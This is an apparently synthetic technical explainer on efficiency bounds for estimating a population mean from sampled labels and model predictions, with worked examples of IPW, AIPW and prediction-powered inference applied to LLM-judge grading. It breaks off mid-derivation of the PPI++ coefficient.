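# The efficiency bound for estimating a population mean from sampled labels and model predictions

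## Estimating an average from a few labels and many predictions

Many surveys and evaluations estimate an average over a large population of items whose true values are hard to determine. A machine-learning model can often predict every item's value with little effort, while people or instruments determine the true values of a few. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) applied semiparametric theory to incomplete data. In this form, the theory gives a lower limit, called the efficiency bound, on the large-sample variance of any well-behaved method of combining the predictions with the true values.

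Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from a chatbot and wants to know what share of them is acceptable. People have graded a random sample of 500, and a language model acting as an automatic judge has graded all 10,000. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes the same setup in medicine, where experts confirm a diagnosis for part of a large cohort, and in environmental monitoring, where satellite images cover every location and field teams visit only some.

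The simplest estimate is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 60% of the answers are truly acceptable, and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It then accepts 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66%. Grading a million more answers would only make the 66% more precise, because the judge's average estimates the judge's own acceptance rate, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through these same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and find that the two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true share is 75%. The judge's acceptance rate overstates the true share below that point and understates it above.

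Real gaps can be much larger. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) compared a judge with human consensus on 200 answers to questions about videos. When the worked examples in its prompt favoured acceptance three to one, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%. With balanced examples, the judge's rate came within 1.5 points of the human rate, but largely because its errors happened to cancel. In one such run, it made 40 false acceptances and 42 false rejections. Human grades were needed to tell which prompt gave the more accurate rate.

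Averaging the 500 human grades avoids the bias. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.3 points either way. If people had graded all 10,000 answers, it would extend about one point. The average of the human grades also ignores the judge's verdicts on the other 9,500 answers. Those verdicts are informative, because with the error rates above, 82% of the answers the judge accepts are acceptable, compared with 18% of those it rejects.

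### The data, and how labels come to be missing

Each item has features X, which are always known, and an outcome Y, which is known only for some items. For a chatbot's answer, X is the text, the question and anything computed from them, including the judge's score S. The indicator R is 1 if the item has a label and 0 otherwise. For each item we observe (X, R, RY), where the product RY equals Y if the item is labelled and 0 if it is not, whatever its outcome. We want to estimate the population mean, θ = E[Y].

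| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, N, M | Number of labelled items, of unlabelled items, and of all items (M = n + N) |
| X, Y, R | Features, true outcome, and labelling indicator |
| S | Score: the model's prediction for an item, a function of X |
| θ | Population mean of Y, the quantity to estimate |
| π(x), or π | Labelling probability: the chance that an item with features x gets a label |
| μ(x) | Conditional mean E[Y \| X = x]; written E[Y \| S] when only the score is in use |
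| f(x) | Any prediction function that an estimator uses, good or bad |
| r² | Share of the variance of Y that the best linear function of S explains |
| η² | Share of the variance of Y that the best function of S of any shape explains |

In the chatbot example, M = 10,000, n = 500 and N = 9,500. Every answer had the same chance of human grading, π = n/M = 0.05, regardless of its text or quality. Labels are therefore missing completely at random, which means R is independent of the pair (X, Y).

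A company might prefer to send 20% of its medical answers to graders and 2% of its small talk. Labelling now depends on the features, but among answers with the same features it is still independent of the outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X) = π(X). This condition is called missing at random. Donald Rubin's 1976 definition concerned only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, but *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) lists several authors who cited Rubin for a stronger condition covering every pattern that could occur. The stronger condition is needed here because it justifies claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*.

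If the analyst picks items for labelling at random, with probabilities that depend only on X, the condition holds by design. It fails when graders skip answers they find hopeless, or when the labels come from users who complain. Song and colleagues compared several methods on housing-price data in which whether a label was missing depended on the outcome. Every method went wrong, including the plain average of labelled cases. Adding features doesn't always fix the problem. Mathur and colleagues show that a fully observed extra variable can create a dependence between outcome and missingness that was absent without it. Income appeared to be such a variable in their study of a Stockholm health survey.

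π(x) must also be above zero for every kind of item in the population, and most theorems require it to be above some fixed positive number. If the graders read only English, the French answers get no labels, and reweighting the English answers cannot make up for that.

### Weighting the labelled items

When labelling rates differ, the plain average of the labelled outcomes leans towards the items that were likely to get labels. Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW), which *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, counts each labelled item 1/π(X) times and divides by the number of all items:

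θ̂(IPW) = (1/M) Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

An example with three answers shows how IPW works. Their true grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the acceptable share is 2/3, and their labelling probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The plain average of the sampled labels has an expected value of 37/48, about 77%, which is too high. Under IPW, the first answer always contributes 1, the second contributes 0 with or without a label, and the third contributes 4 if it is labelled and 0 if not. The estimate is the average of these three contributions, so it is 5/3 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 3/4. Its expected value is 5/12 + 3/12 = 2/3, the true share.

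Any single estimate is also terrible, since it is either 33% or 167%. IPW removes the bias but doesn't control the variance, and it doesn't use the predictions.

### Adding the predictions

Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) starts from a prediction for every item and uses the labels to correct it:

θ̂(f) = (1/M) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / π(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ].

Suppose that a model predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for the same three answers. Their contributions become:

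| Answer | Y | π | f | IPW, labelled / unlabelled | AIPW, labelled / unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 / never | 1 / never |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0 / 0 | −0.2 / 0.2 |
| Third | 1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 4 / 0 | 1.6 / 0.8 |

The expected contributions are still 1, 0 and 1. The estimate now ranges from 53% to 93%, because the large weight of 4 multiplies an error of 0.2 instead of the whole outcome.

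The estimator is unbiased for any f fixed in advance, provided that π is known. Given an item's X and Y, only R is random. Because labels are missing at random, R has expected value π(X), so R/π(X) has expected value 1 and the correction term has expected value Y − f(X). Adding f(X) gives Y, and averaging over the population gives E[Y] = θ. The argument does not require f to be accurate, and setting f to zero proves that IPW is unbiased. The argument fails if the analyst trains f on the same labels that enter the correction, because f then depends on R and Y.

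With a constant π = n/M, the formula reduces to the average prediction over all items plus the average residual over the labelled ones. Prediction-powered inference, a recent method that uses machine-learning predictions in this way, is closely related. Scholars disagree on whom to credit for the general form. Bang and Robins (2005) trace it to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, while *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel and coauthors. Song and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long known the constant-π version as the difference estimator.

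If unbiasedness holds for every f, the choice of f can only matter through the variance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give it exactly, for independent labelling decisions:

M × Var(θ̂(f)) = Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1) ].

The first term is the variance that would remain if every item had a label, since the M items are a sample. The second is the variance added by the missing labels, which would be zero with a perfect predictor. For the 10,000 answers, with π = 0.05, the factor 1/π − 1 is 19. The judge is wrong on 18% of the answers, so its mean squared error is 0.18.

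| Prediction used | M × variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every answer (IPW) | 11.64 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 4.80 | 2.2 |
| The judge's verdict | 3.66 | 1.9 |
| None needed: people grade all 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that each answer is drawn independently with probability 5%. If the company instead draws exactly 500 answers, the variance of Y − f replaces its mean square, so a constant error in f has no effect. Setting f to zero then gives the ordinary average of the human grades, with a figure of 4.80, and the judge's figure drops to 3.59. The ratio 4.80 / 3.59, about 1.34, is the sample efficiency factor. With the judge, 500 human grades give about the same precision as 668 without it. This is a modest gain from 10,000 automatic verdicts, and some other f built from the same verdicts might do better.

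### What an efficiency bound is

Answering that question for every estimator, not only for AIPW with a particular f, requires some definitions. As M grows under a fixed labelling rule, the error of a typical estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and the distribution of the error multiplied by √M approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some variance V. This V is the asymptotic variance, and the standard error is roughly √(V/M). Unless stated otherwise, variances from here on are on this scale, which is M times the variance of the estimator.

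An influence function φ splits the error into contributions from single items:

θ̂ − θ = (1/M) Σ φ(Xᵢ, Rᵢ, RᵢYᵢ) + a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/√M.

Nabi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions*, likens φ to a gradient, the first-order term in a Taylor expansion. The contributions average to zero over the population, and their variance is V. Kennedy (2017), in *Semiparametric theory*, notes that an estimator has essentially only one influence function, so φ fully determines its large-sample behaviour. For AIPW with known π there is no remainder, and φ = f(X) + (R/π(X))(Y − f(X)) − θ. In the chatbot example, an answer that the judge accepts contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if no person grades it and 1 − 20 − 0.6 = −19.6 if a person rejects it. These labelled mistakes are rare but make up most of the variance.

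A lower limit on V makes sense only with some restriction on the estimators. For example, suppose a rule gives exactly 50% whenever the average of the n human grades is within n^(−1/4) of 50%, and otherwise gives the average itself. If the true share is 50%, the rule's variance falls to zero in the limit, which no estimator that doesn't favor a particular value could match. But with n = 500, the rule gives 50% whenever the average is within about 21 points of 50%, so it still gives 50% almost every time when the true share is 60%. The rule is a variant of one by Joseph Hodges, and *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) shows that this method can improve on any given estimator at chosen true values.

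Regularity rules such estimators out. An estimator is regular if the limiting distribution of its error stays the same when the true distribution shifts by an amount of order 1/√M, which is too small for the data to detect reliably. According to *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), an irregular estimator can beat the bound only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, and no estimator can beat it in the worst case over a small neighbourhood of the true distribution.

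The efficiency bound is the smallest asymptotic variance that a regular estimator can have, and the influence function with that variance is the efficient influence function. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) notes that in a parametric model the bound is the Cramér–Rao bound. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (2026) restates a theorem due to Hájek, which says that the limiting error of any regular estimator behaves like a normal variable whose variance equals the bound, plus independent noise.

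The theory is semiparametric because the target is a single number and the rest of the distribution is unrestricted. X may have any distribution and Y may depend on X in any way, so the bound requires no assumption about the judge's errors. A parametric analyst might instead assume that the chance of an acceptable answer follows a logistic curve in the judge's score, with two unknown coefficients. That assumption can lower the bound, but the lower bound holds only if the curve is correct.

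In large samples, no regular estimator based on the observed (X, R, RY) can have a variance below the bound. The bound depends on which data are observed. A better judge adds a new feature and can lower the bound, as can a labelling rule that assigns human graders to the answers where the judge is least reliable. Discarding the text and keeping only the judge's score can raise it. If graders skip the hopeless answers, an estimator's variance can equal the bound even though the estimator is centred on the wrong number.

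The bound also doesn't guarantee anything at a particular sample size. With 30 labels, the remainder it neglects may be as large as the leading term, and an estimator that reaches the bound in theory can be less accurate than a cruder one. *Theory for Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference* therefore recommends starting with a simple f when labels are scarce and adding flexibility only where the improvement in prediction outweighs the extra variance.

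## The efficiency bound of Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao

Robins and colleagues studied regression when one of the regressors is missing for some participants. For example, an epidemiologist may want to relate the risk of a disease to age and diet. Everyone in the study has reported their age, but diet records are expensive to process, so most participants have no usable record. Robins and colleagues proposed a class of estimators that give each complete record an inverse-probability weight, and they proved that the best estimator in the class reaches the efficiency bound. They also proved that every regular estimator whose error splits into contributions from single items behaves, in large samples, like some member of the class. The estimators that other statisticians had already published also belong to the class, but they are usually inefficient.

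They proved this by solving a more general problem. Their result covers any semiparametric model in which data are missing at random and the probability of a complete record stays above some positive number. The missing variable can be a regressor or an outcome.

The population mean is the simplest special case. Graham (2008), in *Efficiency bounds for missing data models with semiparametric restrictions*, defines the target as the value of θ that solves E[ψ(X, Y, θ)] = 0 for a known function ψ, and the mean is the case ψ = Y − θ. In a regression, an analyst can multiply the residual by any function of the regressors and the product will still average zero. This gives infinitely many valid equations, and missing data can change which of them is best. Finding the best one often means solving an integral equation, according to Yu and Nan (2006), in *A Revisit of Semiparametric Regression Models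 with Missing Data*. For the mean of an otherwise unrestricted population, the analyst doesn't have to search for the best equation because E[Y − θ] = 0 is the only one available.

Robins and Rotnitzky (1995), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Multivariate Regression Models with Missing Data*, turned to missing outcomes, the situation of a company with ungraded answers. Their models restrict only the means of several correlated outcomes, such as repeated measurements on the same patient. They derived the bound for outcomes missing at random and showed that it stays the same if the outcomes are missing completely at random. Even then, generalized estimating equations, a widely used regression method, are inefficient except in special cases, and so is the plain average of the human grades.

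Graham cites Proposition 2.3 of the 1994 paper for the efficient influence function. *Doubly Robust Estimation*, a chapter of University of Oxford course notes, credits the AIPW estimator to the 1995 paper. Kang and Schafer (2007) also cite the 1995 paper for the property that such estimators converge on the true mean if either the outcome model or the labelling model is right, but Bang and Robins trace that property to a 1999 paper by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins.

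### Which influence functions are possible

Suppose the analyst knows π(X), as happens when the analyst designed the labelling. If every item had a label, the only influence function would be Y − θ, which is that of the sample mean. When some labels are missing, an influence function φ can depend only on the observed data, (X, R, RY), and must satisfy E[φ | X, Y] = Y − θ.

To find that condition, imagine changing the population slightly. Multiply the joint density of X and Y by 1 + t·s(X, Y), where t is a small number and s is any bounded function that averages zero. This makes some kinds of item a little more common and others a little rarer. The true mean moves by t·E[(Y − θ) s(X, Y)]. An estimator with influence function φ moves, to first order, by t·E[φ s(X, Y)]. A regular estimator has to follow the true mean in every such direction, so the two expressions must agree for every choice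 of s. That is possible only if

E[φ | X, Y] = Y − θ.

The IPW influence function, (R/π(X))(Y − θ), meets this condition because R/π(X) has expected value 1 given X and Y. Any other valid φ therefore equals the IPW influence function plus a term whose expected value given X and Y is zero.

Yu and Nan, who rewrote the 1994 proofs because they found them "difficult and short on intuition", show how little freedom this leaves. Call the extra term a₁(X, Y) for an item with a label and a₀(X) for an item without one. It cannot depend on Y in the unlabelled case, because nobody has observed Y. Averaging over the labelling gives

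π(X) a₁(X, Y) + (1 − π(X)) a₀(X) = 0.

Since a₀ does not involve Y, a₁ cannot involve it either, and a₀ fixes a₁ completely. Writing h for a₀, every influence function has the form

φ = (R/π(X)) (Y − θ) − ((R − π(X))/π(X)) h(X),

where h can be any function of the features with finite variance. Tsiatis and Davidian, in their *Comment* (2008) on Kang and Schafer's article, describe this form as well known from the 1994 paper.

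Setting h(X) = f(X) − θ and collecting terms turns this into f(X) + (R/π(X))(Y − f(X)) − θ, which is the influence function of AIPW with prediction function f. So for any regular estimator with an influence function, there is some f for which AIPW has the same large-sample variance. An analyst who matches items, reweights them or fills in the missing outcomes with a model is indirectly choosing an f. Finding the best estimator therefore reduces to finding the best f.

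### Minimising the variance

Let U = (R/π)(Y − θ) be the IPW contribution and let W = (R − π)/π, where π stands for π(X). W is −1 for an item without a label and (1 − π)/π for an item with one, and it averages zero among items with the same features. Every influence function has the form U − W·h(X) for some function h, and we want the h that gives the smallest variance.

This is a least-squares problem. An ordinary regression subtracts from the outcome the combination of regressors that leaves the smallest residual variance, and at the solution the residual is uncorrelated with every regressor. Here U is the outcome and the regressors are all variables of the form W·g(X), for every function g. Geometrically, the best W·h is the projection of U onto the space of those variables. Two conditional averages are enough to find it:

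E[U W | X] = ((1 − π)/π) (μ(X) − θ), and E[W² | X] = (1 − π)/π.

Both follow from R being 1 with probability π, whatever the outcome. The residual U − W·h(X) is uncorrelated with W·g(X) when

E[ ((1 − π)/π) (μ(X) − θ − h(X)) g(X) ] = 0.

This must hold for every g, including g = μ − θ − h. With that choice the left side is an average of squares, which is zero only if h(X) = μ(X) − θ wherever π is below 1. Where π equals 1, W is zero and the choice of h has no effect. Substituting this h gives the efficient influence function:

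φ* = μ(X) − θ + (R/π(X)) (Y − μ(X)).

The best f is therefore the conditional mean μ.

Graham arrives at the same formula by listing what the analyst knows. The IPW contribution U averages zero at the true θ. R/π(X) − 1 also averages zero among items with any given features, because the analyst knows the labelling probabilities. An estimator based only on the first fact ignores the second. If one kind of answer happens to receive more labels than its probability implies, the analyst can see the surplus in the data and correct for it. φ* is what remains of U after that correction.

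The variance of φ* is easy to calculate, because μ(X) − θ depends only on the features and the weighted residual averages zero among items with the same features. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

V* = Var(μ(X)) + E[ Var(Y | X) / π(X) ].

The efficiency bound has two terms. The first, Var(μ(X)), measures how much the average outcome differs between kinds of item. It would remain even if the analyst knew μ perfectly, since the M items are only a sample of the population and may contain too many easy or difficult ones. It does not depend on the labelling probability because every item's features are known. The second, E[Var(Y | X)/π(X)], measures the variation in outcomes that the features cannot explain. Only labels provide information about this variation, so the conditional variance is divided by the labelling probability, π(X).

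If π is constant, dividing the bound by M gives the variance of the estimator itself:

Var(μ(X))/M + E[Var(Y | X)]/n.

The explainable part of the outcome is averaged over all M items and the unexplainable part over the n labelled ones. If people labelled every item, n would equal M and the two variance terms would add up to Var(Y)/M, the variance of an ordinary sample mean.

μ is of course unknown, so no analyst can simply plug it in. Robins and colleagues proposed adaptive estimators that learn the optimal function from the data. Some of them reach the bound only if a working model is right, and others reach it more generally.

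### The cost of using some other prediction function

An AIPW contribution can be rearranged as

f(X) + (R/π)(Y − f(X)) = Y + W (Y − f(X)).

Given X and Y, this has mean Y and variance ((1 − π)/π)(Y − f(X))², because only the labelling is still random. Adding the variance of the conditional mean to the average of the conditional variance gives the formula that Zrnic and Candès use:

M × Var(θ̂(f)) = Var(Y) + E[ ((1 − π)/π) (Y − f(X))² ].

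Among items with the same features, the squared error (Y − f)² averages Var(Y | X) + (f − μ)². The first of these quantities does not depend on f, and together with Var(Y) it adds up to the bound. So

M × Var(θ̂(f)) = V* + E[ ((1 − π)/π) (f(X) − μ(X))² ].

The excess depends on the distance between f and μ, so it can be zero even if f is often wrong about individual outcomes. If half the answers to a certain kind of question are acceptable and the text gives no way to tell which, the best prediction for each answer is 0.5. A judge that guesses confidently and is right half the time would do worse.

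The factor (1 − π)/π gives errors in f the most weight where labels are rarest. For the company that sends 20% of its medical answers and 2% of its small talk to graders, the factor is 4 for medical answers and 49 for small talk. An error of 0.1 in f therefore adds 0.04 to the average for medical answers and 0.49 for small talk.

With a constant π and a fixed number of labels, a constant error in f has no effect, as in the example with exactly 500 graded answers. When each item enters a separate lottery, the number of labels varies by chance. If f is too high by c for every item, the AIPW formula adds c through the average prediction and subtracts c times the number of labels divided by πM, so the two amounts do not quite cancel. Replacing the planned π with the labelled fraction n/M makes them cancel exactly. The excess is then ((1 − π)/π)·Var(f(X) − μ(X)), which constant errors do not change.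 Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this version of the formula, scaled per label. Lee and Kim (2026), in *MEC*, state that the prediction-powered estimator is efficient if and only if the predictor equals μ. This is slightly too strict, because μ plus a constant gives the same estimate in their formula.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot answers, half to everyday questions and half to hard mathematics problems. People would accept 90% of the everyday answers and 30% of the mathematics answers. Each answer has a 10% chance of being graded, so there are about 100 labels. The only useful feature is the kind of question.

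The overall mean is θ = 0.6. Each group mean is 0.3 away from it, so Var(μ(X)) = 0.09. The outcome has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in one group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the other, or 0.15 on average. The bound is 0.09 + 0.15/0.1 = 1.59.

| Estimator | M × variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPW, dividing by πM | 5.64 | 0.075 |
| Mean of the labelled answers | 2.40 | 0.049 |
| Efficiency bound | 1.59 | 0.040 |
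| People grade all 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.015 |

Plain IPW does badly because it always divides by 100, the expected number of labels. If 110 answers happen to get labels and 60% of them are acceptable, the estimate is 66%. Dividing by the actual number of labels reduces the asymptotic variance from 5.64 to 2.40. The difference is 9 × 0.6² = 3.24, because IPW uses f = 0 where the best constant is 0.6.

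The labelled mean still depends on which mix of questions happens to be labelled. If 58 of 100 labels fall on everyday answers, its expected value given that mix is 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.3, or about 65%. The analyst can see that the full set contains equal numbers of both kinds, and can avoid this error by averaging the graded answers within each group and weighting the two averages equally. Estimating the mix from about 100 answers adds 0.09/0.1 = 0.90 to the labelled mean's variance, while the efficient estimator uses all 1,000 answers and adds only 0.09. This difference of 0.81 accounts for the entire gap between 2.40 and 1.59. Graham cites a 1998 result by Jinyong Hahn that the labelled mean's loss of efficiency is proportional to Var(μ(X)) in general.

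The ratio 2.40/1.59 is 1.51, so 100 labels used efficiently are worth about 151 used alone. Other choices of f lead to other variances:

| Prediction for everyday / mathematics | Dividing by πM | Dividing by the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 5.64 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.3 / 0.9 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.7 / 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

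The predictions 0.7 and 0.1 are both too low by 0.2, so dividing by the number of labels makes them work as well as the true group means. The predictions 0.8 and 0.4 are closer to the group means, but they understate the difference between the groups, which adding a constant can't correct. The predictions 0.3 and 0.9 reverse the order of the groups, and using them is much worse than ignoring them.

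### Checking the bound with ordinary parameters

This example is small enough that we can check the bound without semiparametric theory. The features and the outcome each take two values, so there are three unknowns: the share q of everyday questions in the population, the acceptance rate p₁ for everyday questions, and the acceptance rate p₂ for mathematics. The target is θ = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂. Because the unknowns are just three numbers, the standard Cramér–Rao bound applies.

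All 1,000 answers are informative about q, so its estimate has variance 0.5 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.00025. About 50 labels are informative about p₁, which gives 0.09/50 = 0.0018, and about 50 about p₂, which gives 0.21/50 = 0.0042. In large samples the errors of the three estimates are uncorrelated. A small error in q changes θ by p₁ − p₂ = 0.6 times as much, and an error in either acceptance rate changes θ by half as much. The variance of the best estimate of θ is therefore

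0.6² × 0.00025 + 0.5² × 0.0018 + 0.5² × 0.0042 = 0.00159.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1.59 again. Of this, q contributes 0.09, the same as Var(μ(X)), and the two acceptance rates contribute the remaining 1.50.

The check also works for richer features. Graham's proof assumes that the data can take only finitely many known values, so the unknowns are again ordinary parameters, and the resulting information bound matches the 1994 formula. The formula contains only averages and variances, so it can be stated without that assumption. Distributions on finitely many values can come arbitrarily close to any other distribution that obeys the same restrictions, and Graham uses a 1992 theorem by Gary Chamberlain to conclude that the bound holds in general.

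### Whether a prediction model changes the bound

The bound depends on μ(X), Var(Y | X), π(X) and the distribution of the features X. A score S that a model computes from X changes none of these, because S is a function of X and so E[Y | X, S] = E[Y | X]. In the example, the bound is 1.59 however accurate the judge is, and it is also 1.59 without a judge. It stays the same even if the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, provided that the randomness is unrelated to the true outcome.

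The bound describes large samples, and with enough labels an analyst could learn μ from the labels alone. A few dozen grades each are enough for the two group means above. But if X is the full text of an answer, 100 grades are far too few to learn μ. A large language model is valuable then because it has already learned much that those grades could not teach, and its score may be close to μ. A good model helps an estimator come near the bound at realistic sample sizes.

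If the analyst assumed that the model's predictions equal μ exactly, the bound would drop from 1.59 to Var(μ(X)) = 0.09. The labels would then be unnecessary, and the best estimate would be the average prediction over all 1,000 answers. If the assumption is wrong, that estimate has the bias of an uncorrected judge. Graham studies weaker assumptions about the shape of μ, for example that some features enter it linearly while others enter through an unknown function. These can also lower the bound if they are true.

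Many evaluations keep the scores and throw away everything else. The score is then the only feature, and if π is constant the bound becomes

Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)]/π.

According to van der Laan and van der Laan, an estimator that uses E[Y | S] as its prediction function is efficient in this reduced problem. The score-only bound exceeds the full-feature bound by ((1 − π)/π)·E[(μ(X) − E[Y | S])²], which is the excess-variance formula with f = E[Y | S]. If the labelling probabilities differ, the analyst has to keep them along with the scores, since labels may not be missing at random given the score alone.

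The loss from using only the score depends on which answers the score distinguishes. A judge that gives every everyday answer 0.7 and every mathematical answer 0.1 separates the two groups perfectly, so the score-only bound is still 1.59. The bound is also 1.59 for the judge that ranks the groups the wrong way round, giving everyday answers 0.3 and mathematical answers 0.9. Using its scores as they are produces a variance of 4.83, but the labels would soon be enough to learn that answers scored 0.3 are acceptable 90% of the time. A linear correction is enough to fix a score that takes only two values.

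Suppose instead that the judge predicts the kind of question from the text and is right 80% of the time for both kinds. Answers it classifies as belonging to everyday questions are acceptable in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of cases, and the others in 42%. Var(E[Y | S]) is then 0.18² = 0.0324 and the remaining variance is 0.2076, so the score-only bound is 0.0324 + 2.076, or about 2.11. No correction of this score can do better than that in large samples, but an analyst who had kept the kind of question could reach 1.59.

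A score can lower the full-feature bound only if it contains information that X lacks. For example, the score would be a new feature if the judge read the user's follow-up message, which the company did not store.

### Separate samples, and targets that predictions cannot help

The derivation assumed that the analyst draws M items and then runs a labelling lottery for each of them. Often the data come instead as two separate files, one with n labelled items and one with N unlabelled ones, both of fixed size. The classical theory does not cover this directly, because the items no longer form a single sample of identically distributed records. Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, derived the bound for this case, for any target with an efficient influence function φ(X, Y) when every label is present. Per label, it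 is

Var(φ) − (N/M)·Var(E[φ | X]).

For the mean, φ is Y − θ, and the expression becomes Var(Y) − (1 − π)·Var(μ(X)). In the example, this is 0.24 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.159. Dividing by π = 0.1 to convert from variance per label to variance per item gives 1.59. Xu and colleagues prove that the two bounds agree for every target, not only the mean. Because the labelling probability is known, the number of labels contains no information about the target, so fixing that number in advance loses no information.

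Their version also covers the case, excluded by the 1994 theory, where unlabelled items so outnumber labelled ones that π approaches zero. The bound per label then falls to E[Var(Y | X)], which is 0.15 in the example. With 100 labels and an unlimited supply of ungraded answers, the standard error cannot go below √(0.15/100), or 0.0387. It is already 0.0399 with 900 ungraded answers, so collecting more would barely reduce it.

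For some targets, unlabelled items do not help, however many there are. Xu and colleagues call a target well-specified if it depends only on the relation between features and outcome, not on the mix of features. Suppose the chance that an answer is acceptable falls by exactly two percentage points for every extra hundred words. That slope is the same in a collection of short answers as in a collection of long ones, so knowing the distribution of lengths gives no information about it, and E[φ | X] is zero. The bound is therefore the same with or without unlabelled data, and no model trained on independent data can improve on an efficient estimate from the labels, however accurate the model is.

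An earlier simulation, in the paper that introduced PPI++ (a tuned version of prediction-powered inference), showed gains for regression models of this kind, which appeared to contradict this result. Xu and colleagues found that the simulated predictions were the true outcomes plus random noise. Such predictions contain information about Y that no function of X could provide. The gains disappeared when Xu and colleagues instead used predictions from an independent model.

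The mean is normally not well-specified, because θ = E[μ(X)] depends on the mix of features. If everyday questions made up 60% of the population instead of 50%, with both acceptance rates unchanged, the mean would rise from 0.60 to 0.66. Unlabelled answers help to estimate the mix, and therefore the mean. The exception is a population in which μ(X) is the same for every item. Var(μ(X)) is then zero, the bound equals Var(Y)/π, and the labelled mean already reaches it.

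Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 labelled items, two features and unlabelled shares from 10% to 90%, simulating 1,000 datasets for each setting. In one setting, the outcome was a linear function of the features plus noise. With 90% of items unlabelled, the lowest possible standard error under their formula was about 0.039, compared with 0.078 for the labelled mean. A simple linear regression on the features reached the bound, and more flexible curves did slightly worse because they had more coefficients to estimate. In a second setting, the relation was curved, and only the flexible methods with enough terms came close to the bound. Predictions from a random forest trained on independent data worked well in both settings, while predictions made of pure noise left the result about as precise as the labelled mean. When the features had no relation to the outcome, none of the methods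 improved on the labelled mean.

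## Prediction-powered inference and the single linear coefficient

AIPW reaches the efficiency bound when its prediction function is the conditional mean μ. An analyst with a ready-made model has a score S instead, and S may be far from μ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method for this situation. It requires no assumption about the model's accuracy, only that the model's training data were separate from the data in the study. To estimate a mean, prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the average score of the unlabelled items and adds the average error on the labelled ones:

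θ̂(PPI) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ over unlabelled items + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ) over labelled items.

The two averages use different items, so they are independent and their variances add:

Var(θ̂(PPI)) = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

One application in the paper estimates the share of galaxies that have spiral arms. The data were 1,364,122 images with human classifications from Galaxy Zoo 2, a citizen-science project, and a computer-vision model supplied the predictions. In each of 100 trials, the researchers kept the labels of a random sample and hid the others. PPI needed 189 labels to reject the hypothesis that at most 20% of galaxies are spirals, while inference from the labels alone needed 449. An interval based only on the predictions did not contain the true share.

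With more than a million unlabelled images, the first variance term is negligible, so the ratio 449/189, or about 2.4, implies that the variance of the model's errors was roughly 42% of the variance of the outcome. In another application, predictions from satellite images reduced the number of labelled parcels needed to detect deforestation in the Amazon from 35 to 21.

A poor score can make PPI less precise than the labels alone. Writing Var(Y − S) as Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2Cov(Y, S) shows that PPI has the smaller variance only if

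Cov(Y, S)/Var(S) > (1 + n/N)/2.

The left side is the slope of a regression of Y on S. If unlabelled items are plentiful, the condition requires the outcome to rise by more than 0.05 on average when the score rises by 0.10. A reversed score fails this condition, and so does a score that ranks items well but greatly exaggerates the differences between them. In *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for PPI estimators that average the scores of all items, with a threshold of exactly one half for the mean.

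### Tuning the coefficient

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this weakness by multiplying the score by a coefficient λ:

θ̂(λ) = Ȳ + λ (S̄_N − S̄_n).

Here Ȳ is the average label, S̄_N is the average score of the unlabelled items and S̄_n that of the labelled ones. Setting λ = 0 gives the labels alone, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The two average scores have the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased for every λ fixed in advance. Its variance is

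Var(Y)/n + λ² Var(S) (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, S)/n.

This is a quadratic in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient:

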